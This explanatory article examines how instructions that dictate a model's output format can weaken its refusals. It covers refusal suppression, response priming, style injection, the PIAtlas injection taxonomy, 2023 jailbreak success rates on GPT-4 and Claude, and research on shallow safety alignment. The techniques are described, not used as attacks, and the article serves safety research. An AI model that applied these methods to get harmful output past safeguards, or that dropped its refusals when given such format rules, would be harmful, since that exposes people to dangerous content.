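# Prompts that tell a language model to abandon its normal output format and grammar, and why they can weaken its safeguards

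## How a chat model produces its usual format and its refusals

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a vast amount of text. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer messages, usually in correct grammar, with a polite tone and a tidy layout. A *format override* is an instruction that replaces the wording, layout, language or grammar that a model or application would otherwise use in its output. Many are harmless, such as a teacher's request for a rhyming explanation of the water cycle or a programmer's request for a list of numbers with no sentence around it.

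Chat models also decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Any such response is a *refusal*, however the model words it. Some format overrides make refusals less likely because a single process in the model produces both the layout of an answer and the decision to give one.

### Text, one token at a time

A model reads and writes *tokens*. A token can be a word or a piece of a word, as OpenAI (2025) explains in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model calculates how probable each entry in the vocabulary is as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or a weighted random draw, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model emits a token reserved for that purpose, or when the text reaches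 a length limit. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. If x is the prompt and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A chat model generates a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" one token at a time, the same way it generates any other reply. Whatever the network has computed about the dangers of a request affects the reply only through the probabilities of the next token. (Many products also put separate filters around the model.) Each token's probability depends on the prompt, so a demand about layout can raise or lower the chance that a refusal begins. After the first token, the probabilities also depend on what the model has already written in the reply. If a reply has started "Sure, here is", a refusal in the next few words is improbable because text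 seldom continues that way.

### What each stage of training leaves behind

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. Most companies keep the details private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so Olmo 3 is a good example.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, Olmo 3 learned to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web and academic papers, and then another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and many styles from its training text but has no settled way of responding to anyone. Given the question "What is 2 + 2?", it may answer, or it may continue with "What is 3 + 3?", as a school worksheet would. *The Unlocking Spell on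 Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures of base models: they repeat the question, invent further questions, or keep adding context to it. The line between pretraining and the next stage has since blurred a little, because the Olmo team deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of pretraining.

*Instruction tuning* trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the team used 2.15 million prompts covering chat, mathematics, code, science, many languages and the use of tools. From these examples, the model learns to answer and then stop, and it picks up whatever style the answers share. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so Olmo presumably picked up some of that model's style. Developers also deliberately train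 the model to obey format requests. About 137,000 of the prompts drill precise instruction following, which means obeying checkable demands about the answer, such as a word limit.

*Preference tuning* then shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. This tends to make the model's answers longer. In one batch of Olmo's preference data, judged by a GPT model, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the other in a fifth of the pairs. The team wanted shorter replies, so it cut the permitted difference to 100 tokens for ordinary chat. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) also found longer responses in finished models of the time. Tuned models left out irrelevant material and combined in one response the information that a base model would spread over several. Olmo's last stage, reinforcement learning,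 rewards good answers to chat, mathematics and coding prompts.

*Safety training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Olmo 3 includes it in other training stages instead of giving it a separate one. Three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the instruction-tuning prompts, roughly 5 percent, and about a tenth of the preference-tuning prompts. The larger chat model scored 92.1 on the team's safety tests after instruction tuning, 88.9 after preference tuning and 89.5 at the end of training, so stages devoted mostly to other goals appear to affect this behaviour too.

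OpenAI's Model Spec shows most clearly what developers want training to produce. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks for Markdown (a light markup for headings, bold type and lists), correct spelling and grammar, and the tone of a courteous colleague. These are guidelines, the lowest rank of rule, which a user may override even implicitly. For example, someone who opens with slang may get slang back. Prohibitions on serious harm have the highest rank, and no user can lift them. Older OpenAI models refused in one short neutral sentence. From GPT-5 on, OpenAI prefers "safe completion", in which the model briefly says why it cannot answer in full and then helps as far as it safely can. A refusal may also follow a requested format. If a user demands iambic pentameter and asks something dangerous, the approved reply declines in verse. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 (*Model Release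 Notes*, 2026), so some of this wording may have changed.

In principle, then, users can override a model's format but not its refusals. The token loop doesn't guarantee that separation, so training has to produce it, and researchers disagree about how deep the effects of tuning go. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which formats to use with people. Lin and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 prompts. They had a tuned model write replies, then checked how the base model would have ranked each token the tuned model chose. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. Across three pairs of small models, only 5 to 7 percent of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of those were stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", or words used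 in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The models differed most near the start of a reply and less as it went on.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a large base model wrote most of each text, and a smaller tuned model supplied a single word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. A few such words were enough to narrow the base model's output to the predictable range typical of tuned models. However, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial, citing work in which performance kept rising with more tuning data.

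The number of tokens changed is a poor measure of how much tuning affects a reply, because one changed word at the start, such as "Sorry" in place of "Sure", can change everything after it. For format overrides, the relevant part of Lin and colleagues' result is that tuning changed style words and refusal words together in those 2023 models, as part of one small group that clusters near the beginning of a reply. Their measurements cannot show whether the same holds for current models, which have had far heavier training.

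### Roles and the markup between them

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with labels that show who supplied each part. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. The Model Spec ranks these sources, with developers above users, and gives tool output no authority of its own.

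Other companies divide the roles differently. "System prompt" usually means the instructions from the application's builder, which OpenAI puts in the "developer" role. Olmo 3 puts tool results in a role named "environment". *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that Gemma 2, a Google model, has no system role.

The labels consist largely of *special tokens*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of language. A *chat template* is the fixed markup, built from these tokens, that shows whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families mark the same role with entirely different tokens. A model depends on the markup it saw in training. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many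 open models, shows two chat models built on the same base model with different markup, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markup.

OpenAI's guide to the format of gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, uses the example of a user who types "What is 2 + 2?". Software puts a start-of-message token in front of the question, then the word "user", then a token that separates this header from the content. It puts an end-of-message token after the question. It then opens a new message with another start token and the word "assistant", and leaves that message unfinished for the model to continue. Hugging Face cautions that without this opening, a chat model may go on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. Developers can also write the first words of the answer, such as the opening of a data record, and let the model complete it. This is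 usually called prefilling.

The model first writes a marker for a channel named "analysis", which holds its reasoning. There it writes that the user wants 2 + 2, that this is simple arithmetic and that it should answer. It then closes that message, opens another in a channel named "final", writes "2 + 2 = 4." and emits a stop token. The application shows the user only the final message. A list of 36 token numbers in the same guide appears to encode exactly this reply. Eight of the tokens encode the visible answer, 18 encode the reasoning, and ten are markup.

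If the user had asked for something that safety training covers, the final message would have opened with a refusal, but the roles, markers and loop would have been the same. OpenAI warns that it did not train the reasoning in the analysis channel to the same safety standards as the final message, so safety training can apply more strongly in one part of the format than in another. The model also learns from training to give weight to the role labels, which are tokens like any others.

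### Two meanings of "template"

A *prompt template*, unlike a chat template, is a reusable prompt with a slot for different requests. "Answer the following question in one word", followed by a gap, is a prompt template. Filling the gap with the sum produces a user message, which the software then wraps in the model's chat template. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes its test prompts in this order, with the placeholders first, then the chat template around them and sometimes a prefilled opening at the end. *DUET* (2026) uses the same prompt wording with different chat templates. Its mathematics prompts for Qwen and Llama models all ask for the answer in a box, where a checking program can find it.

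Anyone can write a prompt template, but the chat template comes with the model, and users of a hosted service normally never see it. In research on attacks, "template" usually means a prompt template, one fixed wording that its author tries on many different requests.

### Attacks and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to make a model produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from the application or user it serves. The same text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

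To study jailbreaks experimentally, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, defined an attack as submitting P′, an altered version of a request P that the model is supposed to refuse. They classified each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic response to P, or unclear, for instance when the model misunderstood and explained how to make a bath bomb. They did not grade the on-topic responses for accuracy because they wanted to know only whether the model still refused.

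Later sections report many results as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that draw a response judged harmful. If 8 of 32 requests draw such a response, the rate is 25 percent. People can judge the responses, but when there are thousands, researchers generally use a *safety judge*, a model or classifier that labels each response as harmful or not. The judge's errors directly affect the rate.

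## What counts as an instruction to abandon normal output rules

A prompt can contain a task, such as explaining the water cycle, and rules about the form of the answer, such as a limit of 100 words. An instruction counts as a format override only if it concerns the form of the answer rather than the task, and changes the form the answer would otherwise have had.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) applied much the same conditions when they collected 1,446 rules of form from real conversations to study how well models follow them. They define a task as an instruction to provide information or do something, and a constraint as a limit on how the model produces the output. To test whether a constraint changed the output, they gave small models 100 tasks without it. They kept the constraint only if each of three judge models found that at least 70 percent of the responses did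 not satisfy it. This removes rules such as "Answer in proper English", which models follow anyway.

Applications have usual formats too. Suppose a weather service tells its model to reply in one plain sentence. A user who demands a table overrides that rule, even though models often produce tables. The same demand would not be an override if the service had already asked for a table.

The definition covers only instructions. It excludes other ways developers can impose a form on a reply, such as prefilling it or using *constrained decoding*, in which software lets the model emit only tokens that a formal grammar permits.

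### What an override can change

Some overrides, called *response priming*, specify how the response must begin. For example, a museum might want its chatbot to start every answer with "Welcome". *RECAST* (2025), which builds training data for instruction following, has templates for this kind of rule, with a blank for the required first word.

Other instructions change which words the model may use. For example, Canaverde and colleagues collected the constraint "Don't use any pronouns". A ban on the words or moves that models usually use to decline is called *refusal suppression*.

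The most familiar formatting instructions set layout or length, such as a bulleted list, a table or a limit of 500 words. *AGENTIF* (2025), which draws its categories from about 100 real instructions to AI agents, also includes small conventions such as putting file names between backticks.

An override can also change the grammar. Users ask for text without commas or articles, and another constraint from *SEQUOR* is "Include grammar mistakes". Finally, an override can change the language or encoding, for instance by asking for an answer only in Chinese or one spelled backwards.

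A *style injection* is an instruction to write in a style that makes the model's usual refusals unlikely. It can specify vocabulary, layout, length or grammar, so it can fall into more than one of these categories.

Other researchers categorize these instructions differently. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) groups the choice of language with required keywords, and puts punctuation and capital letters under format. Canaverde and colleagues count a sonnet as a format and Victorian English as a linguistic guideline. When studying refusals, it makes sense to treat a reply's opening as a separate category, because the first tokens strongly affect whether the rest of the reply is a refusal.

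### Output coercion in the PIAtlas taxonomy

PIAtlas, an October 2026 taxonomy of prompt injections, shows where format overrides fit among other attacks. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classify injected text by how the attacker built it, not by what the attacker wants or how the text reached the model.

They start with an attacker whose request is fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction. It reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs the reasons given, judges the request within its situation and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines one class. The last two columns of the table below show how often each class occurs in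 two sets of attack texts.

| Class | Part the attacker changes | Example | Benchmark texts | Competition texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating system markup | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | Writing the request in a cipher | 5.4% | 68.7% |
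| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be an administrator | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Assigning a persona | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Dictating the first words | 8.4% | 11.8% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis treat their total of six classes as provisional. They compared the classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh. However, nearly half of those categories describe something else, such as the attacker's goal, and they devised both the classes and the comparison themselves.

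Most hostile format overrides belong to output coercion, which requires a hard constraint on the response. A general request to answer carefully or in detail does not qualify. The class contains three techniques, each with six recognisable forms:

- Response priming fixes the opening, gives the model a line to continue, or dictates what its reasoning must contain. One form even requires the model to refuse first and then comply.
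- Refusal suppression bans apologies, warnings, expressions of doubt or refusal itself. It also includes bans on asking for confirmation and on reasoning before answering.
- Forced format demands data with no surrounding prose, a fixed text, an encoded or translated answer, a fragment of the answer, a particular style, or a great length.

Output coercion and format override overlap but are not the same. A ban on asking for confirmation changes what the model does before it acts, but barely changes the form of the answer. PIAtlas also has no separate technique for grammar, so a rule against using articles would probably count as an imposed style. Above all, PIAtlas classifies only text that an attacker uses to override an application's or user's instructions, so it doesn't cover a student's request for a sonnet, which is a format override but not an attack.

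The grouping is partly a matter of choice. An earlier survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), sorts attacks by the model ability each one exploits. It puts style rules, length limits and refusal suppression under "output constraints", but puts affirmative openings under the tendency to continue text. It also counts a change of task, such as asking for a translation instead of an answer, as an output constraint, though this is not a format override under the definition used here.

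### Instructions that resemble format overrides

*Disguised input* changes the form of the request instead of the answer. A question about the water cycle written in verse is disguised input, but a plain question that demands an answer in verse contains a format override. The same distinction applies to foreign languages and ciphers. PIAtlas classifies the question in verse as obfuscation and the demand for an answer in verse as output coercion. A prompt that does both belongs to both classes.

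A *persona* assigns the model an identity. "You are a pirate" will probably change the vocabulary of the reply, but only as a side effect. "Use pirate vocabulary" specifies that change directly, without changing the model's identity. Attackers sometimes use both methods, and Damianakis and Psounis found 75 texts that combine output coercion with a persona.

A command to ignore earlier instructions removes rules without replacing them. If a user tells a chatbot to forget its house style, the model can return to its usual format. The command becomes a format override only when the user also specifies a new format.

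Fake role markup imitates the labels that show where text comes from. PIAtlas classifies a prompt as structural spoofing if it makes up an earlier assistant reply, and as output coercion if it dictates what the assistant must say next. Forbidding a refusal is also output coercion, but arguing that a refusal would be wrong is social engineering.

People can apply these distinctions fairly consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the texts, and Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on whether output coercion was present in 97.7 percent of cases. Only one text was labelled as arguing against a refusal by one and as forbidding it by the other. There was no second human annotator, so the check cannot show whether people who had no part in the taxonomy would apply it the same way.

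### Four borderline cases

A developer's request for JSON, a plain-text data format that other programs can read, is a format override because a chat model would otherwise usually answer in prose. It doesn't break the application's rules, because the developer sets them. Such requests are common. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, collected in January 2024. About 39.7 percent specified an output format or style, and JSON was the most common format after ordinary text. In 44 percent of the templates that demanded JSON, the developer named every field and described what it should contain.

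The same study found restrictions in 35.7 percent of templates. Of these restrictions, 46 percent were exclusions, which tell the model what to leave out. Some forbid any text outside the requested output, which leaves little room for the model to refuse in its usual words. Others tell the model to admit when it does not know an answer, which makes that kind of non-answer more likely. People can write either kind of rule without a hostile purpose.

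*A user wants telegraphic prose without articles.* This replaces the model's usual grammar, so it counts. Whether it also affects refusals depends on how many kinds of words the user wants removed. Without its articles, "I can't help with the request" becomes "I can't help with request", which is still clear. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, defines a telegraphic level that also removes prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs such as "can". The next level keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers. A strict word filter applying that rule would reduce "I cannot help with that" to "help", reversing its meaning. A model has more freedom than a filter and could obey the rule by writing "Request declined". A harmless grammar rule can therefore prevent the usual refusal but leave other ways to decline.

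A request for verse is a format override if the task would still be clear without it. "Explain the water cycle as a sonnet" is an override, because the person would still be asking for an explanation if "as a sonnet" were removed. In "Write a poem about autumn", verse is the task itself, and without the word "poem" it is unclear what the person wants. An override that asks for verse does not forbid a refusal, since a model can also decline in verse, as in the Model Spec's example.

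Suppose a company tells a model not to apologise in a letter to a customer about a delay, perhaps because it blames the courier. The ban is a format override because it changes which words are permitted, and many models would otherwise have apologised. Whether it is also refusal suppression depends on how far the rule reaches. "The letter must not apologise for the delay" applies only to the letter, so the model can still tell the employee that it won't write it. "Never apologise", placed among a chatbot's general instructions, applies to every reply and removes a phrase that models often use to decline, though the company may have intended only the narrower rule.

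### Why wording does not settle intent

An attacker could use the same sentence in each of these cases. "Respond only in JSON" is routine when it comes from the developer. If hidden in a web page an assistant is summarising, it replaces the format the user expects and may be meant to stop the assistant from including a warning. Requiring a particular first word can be a classroom exercise or an attempt to prevent a refusal.

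Even an extreme instruction can be harmless. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to abandon human readability, mix languages freely and replace sentences with symbols. The aim is to pack a text into as few tokens as possible for another language model to read. To protect the content, the prompt forbids the model to round or drop any numbers. The 2024 survey by Lin, Mu and colleagues reprints an attack with very similar wording. It also asks for a compressed text that people cannot read, but it includes a request for help with a chemical weapon. A reader could not tell from the format instructions alone which prompt was dangerous.

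Judging intent requires looking at the request that accompanies the instruction, who supplied the instruction and whose rule it displaces. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately wrote their tests so that an annotator can apply them to the text without guessing the attacker's intent. This works because they apply the tests to collections of known attacks. A filter that used the same tests on everyday traffic would presumably flag prompts from many honest developers.

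### How often output coercion appears in known attacks

Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and had 8,663 of them labelled. Of these, 4,663 are templates from 13 benchmarks, a group they call the curated set. The other 4,000 are a random sample from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to trick a simulated email assistant and could adapt their attacks to its defences.

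Output coercion appears in 391 of the curated templates (8.4 percent) and in about 12 percent of the competition sample. After correcting for labelling errors, the researchers estimate 7.9 percent (95 percent interval 6.1 to 9.5) and 12.6 percent (8.8 to 16.6). The intervals overlap slightly, so this is only modest evidence that adaptive attackers use output coercion more. The difference is far larger for obfuscation, which appears in 5.4 percent of the curated templates and 68.7 percent of the competition sample.

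The curated figure depends heavily on which datasets the collection includes. The ASB benchmark supplies 2,000 of the templates, made by combining 400 tool names with five wrappers. None of them contains output coercion, so excluding ASB would raise the share to nearly 15 percent. The PIArena benchmark supplies only 495 templates, but these include roughly 280 of the 391 that contain output coercion, so excluding it would lower the share to below 3 percent.

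Six of the sources contain no output coercion. They include AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks that researchers often use to test defences for AI agents, and Open-Prompt-Injection, whose attack types are often used to train defences. A good score on these is weak evidence that a defence can withstand an attack that dictates the form of the response. Two sources cover all six classes with genuine injections, but they contain only 154 and 20 templates.

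These percentages count distinct texts, whether or not the attacks worked, so they do not measure danger. Most of the attacks failed, and only 1.4 percent of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their goal. A technique could succeed often despite being rare, or be common because it is easy to generate. The counts also cannot isolate the effect of output coercion, because it appears alone in only 3 of the 391 curated templates. The other 388 combine it with at least one more class, usually a direct instruction. Measuring what the format rule contributes would require testing the same request with and without it.

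Output coercion and social engineering each appear in two of 13 publicly disclosed injection incidents, although social engineering is more than three times as common as output coercion in the curated templates. One of the output coercion incidents, a 2025 attack on GitHub's coding assistant, leaked private data through the output format it required. Thirteen incidents are too few to rank the classes by harm, and most involve systems connected to tools.

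The collection also leaves out jailbreak datasets, because many of those prompts involve no application instructions to override. Refusal suppression began in jailbreak research, so the 8.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how often people use format overrides to get past a model's refusals.

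## How obeying a format rule can displace a refusal

*Competing objectives* is the hypothesis that training to follow instructions and continue text can outweigh training to refuse. If it is right, a model that obeys a rule about wording may stop refusing as a side effect. Wei and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023, and their argument has four steps:

1. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. Training penalises the model for refusing a harmless instruction.
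2. A rule about wording looks harmless, so the model tends to obey it. However, the rule may exclude most of the words with which the model usually refuses.
3. When the model obeys, the tokens that open a typical refusal become less probable, and other openings become more probable. Many of these begin an answer.
4. Text that has begun as an answer seldom turns into a refusal, so the model completes the answer.

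In response priming, the prompt dictates the opening of the response, such as a cheerful promise to help, and a refusal would read oddly after it. In style injection, the prompt restricts how the model writes. Wei and colleagues give the example of a ban on long words, which makes a refusal in the professional prose usual in 2023 unlikely.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict between obeying a format rule and refusing to how developers tune models. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 builds, was trained with a score that rewarded preferred answers but penalised drifting from the pretrained model, and its training still included pretraining text. Even during safety training, then, refusing competes with continuing text in the usual way. They concluded that larger models would have the same problem, because it comes from the training objective.

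The argument has a gap, because a rule may still permit some form of refusal that the model is likely to use.

### The 2023 test

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from spring 2023, so the results are dated. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety tests. They put each request into a series of prompt templates, had the model always choose its most probable next token, and labelled the outcomes by hand. The table shows how many requests got an on-topic response.

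| Instruction added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Response priming with an eager opening | 22% | 0% |
| Response priming with a plain greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Style injection: JSON | 34% | 9% |
| Style injection: short words | 22% | 25% |

The samples are small. For GPT-4, 25 percent means 8 of 32 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percent.

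The most informative comparison is with the inverted rules, which keep the structure of the original list but invite the model to do what the original forbids, such as consider apologising. With the inverted rules, successes fell from eight to none on GPT-4 and from five to none on Claude. A long list of rules therefore does not wear down refusals by itself, and its content matters. The two response-priming rows support the step about continuation. On GPT-4, an eager opening worked on seven requests and a plain greeting on only two, presumably because a refusal can easily follow "Hello".

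Claude v1.3 refused every request under response priming, so dictating the opening of a response does not always make a model comply. The JSON result is harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues also list unusual output formats such as JSON under mismatched generalization, the hypothesis that a model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training did not cover.

Prompts that combined several constraints did far better than prompts with only one, and succeeded on most of the requests with both models. They also included techniques other than format overrides, so their success does not show what format rules can do on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the details of their models private, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, from the replies.

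### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a rule about words can reverse an outcome. Suppose that a harmful request arrives and the model's usual refusals hold 0.92 of the probability for how the reply opens. Compliant openings hold the other 0.08. A format rule then cuts the weight of the usual refusals fiftyfold, to 0.92 / 50 = 0.0184, and leaves the compliant openings alone. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the model rescales both:

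P(refusal) = 0.0184 / (0.0184 + 0.08) ≈ 0.19

The refusals now have about 19 percent of the probability and the compliant openings 81 percent, although nothing has directly favored compliance. If the software sampled from these probabilities, the model would still refuse about one time in five. If each group were a single token and the software always chose the more probable one, the model would go from always refusing to always complying.

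This version leaves out refusals that satisfy the format rule. For example, a rule that bans apologies and the word "cannot" still allows "Request declined". The next table compares three invented models that all refuse 92 percent of the time without the rule. They differ only in what share of those refusals the rule would allow.

| Model | Forbidden refusals | Permitted refusals | Total refusals under the rule |
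|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only its usual refusals | 0.92 | 0 | 19% |
| Occasionally declines in other words | 0.90 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Declines in many ways | 0.46 | 0.46 | 85% |

A safety test without the format rule would give all three models the same score.

A model could do better still if its safety training taught it to decline in whatever form the situation allows. The format rule would then shift probability from forbidden refusals to permitted ones, not to compliance, so the total probability of refusal would stay at 92 percent. The refusal in verse in OpenAI's Model Spec is an example of declining this way. This works as long as the format leaves some way to decline, which it may not when software enforces it.

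### Why the first few tokens matter

The worked example assumes that the opening of a reply determines what follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found evidence for this in two small chat models. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96 percent of cases, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 97 percent. These results are close to the first row of the table above.

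The researchers then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. On their own, they gave harmful responses to 69 and 85 percent of the instructions. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rates fell to between 1 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. Because a base model can already finish a refusal once given its first words, safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by changing a few tokens at the beginning. This seems to have happened here, since the predictions of the chat and base models differed much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones.

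The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest | its first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even when the second is close to one. The model then looks safe until something supplies the first token. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42 percent of cases. After further training on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, it did so in 3 percent.

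Qi and colleagues suggest why ordinary training mainly changes the opening of a reply. The example answers people write for training do not begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so it receives no penalty for that part. However, a chat model differs from its base model in all its tuning, not only in its safety training. Lin and colleagues found that differences between the two were also concentrated near the start of replies to ordinary prompts, so part of the difference is probably chat style.

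Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) later looked for the cause in the training signal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, they argue that a model learns little from tokens it already predicts well. After "Sorry, I can't", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so training mostly changes the beginning. Their measurements on two Llama base models fit this argument. In both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at around 0.5. Their proof assumes that this probability approaches 1, so the proof describes an idealised case.

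Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, give a different reason: early tokens influence everything after them, so they collect more of the training signal. They also list the tokens that are less probable in a chat model than in its base model when the request is harmful. Most are punctuation, formatting marks and common words, and few are harmful in themselves. Tuning thus seems to alter style and safety together, as Lin and colleagues' results also suggested. However, part of the analysis compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

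Newer models have the same weakness further into the reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the first 100 tokens of harmful answers, and it refused to continue less than 25 percent of the time. When they interrupted the answer with the markup that opens a new assistant message, it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model had apparently detected the harm even when it continued the answer.

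Reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, are sensitive to how that reasoning begins. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Forcing the reasoning to start with one safety-related word cut harmful responses from 49 to 20 percent in one model and from 37 to 4 percent in the other. Otherwise, nearly all the reasoning began with a word such as "Okay", even when the model went on to refuse. An agreeable first word therefore makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

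A developer can also separate the decision about whether to refuse from the refusal's opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an explicit assessment and a decision before it responds. The effect of training then peaks around the decision. This might help against format overrides, since a rule about the reply's wording would not necessarily affect the decision, but the experiment did not test that.

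In most of these experiments, the researchers put the tokens into the reply themselves, whereas with a format override the user only asks the model to write them. The results therefore show what tends to happen once a model has obeyed, but not how often it obeys.

### Banned words or a hint about the user

A rule against apologies and warnings might work simply because it bans the words a model needs to refuse. It might also work by indicating that the user wants an answer, since instruction tuning teaches models to give users what they want. Results from the inverted rules of 2023 fit both explanations, because inviting a model to apologise both permits the words and suggests that a refusal would be welcome.

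A better test uses a format rule that has nothing to do with refusing. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They selected 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly as multiple choice but usually refused without the answer options. They varied the instructions around the question and its options. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would start with "I", which is the first word of 99.5 percent of this model's refusals and less than 2 percent of its other replies.

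With no instruction, the probability of a refusal was about 0.5. An instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct option lowered it to about 0.05, which cut the odds of a refusal roughly nineteenfold. A sentence that only described the task, such as one stating that exactly one option was correct, left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Three different phrasings gave similar results, and putting the instruction in the system message rather than the user message made no difference.

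An ordinary exam instruction can therefore displace a refusal without forbidding one or suggesting a hostile purpose. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing words from the reply. A letter-only rule excludes a refusal that opens with "I", but it also makes the answer less revealing than a written explanation, so the model may treat the request as less serious.

Measurements inside Llama suggest that the letter-only rule does more than block the words of a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues compared the model's internal activity with a *refusal direction*, a pattern that distinguishes prompts a model refuses from those it accepts. Questions that Llama mostly refused in open form had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 to this pattern. In multiple-choice form, the same questions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. If the rule had only blocked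 the words, the similarity should have stayed high. When the researchers disabled ten components that push the model towards an answer letter, the probability of a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. This increase adds little evidence, because it did not appear in a second model, Qwen3-8B, or in Llama when the letter-only rule was in the system message.

A model's refusal signal can weaken while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three small Llama and Qwen chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the end of the user's request, the models' internal activity mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, but by the end of the chat-template markup that follows, it mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. Removing that markup lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 96 to 59 percent.

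To check that the two patterns play different roles, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm pattern changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal pattern generally left it at "No". In successful jailbreaks, persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the harm pattern itself. Jailbreak templates weakened the refusal pattern, but in some cases the harm pattern stayed strong. Those templates contained much more than format rules, so they provide only indirect evidence about format overrides. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation between harm and refusal in five model families.

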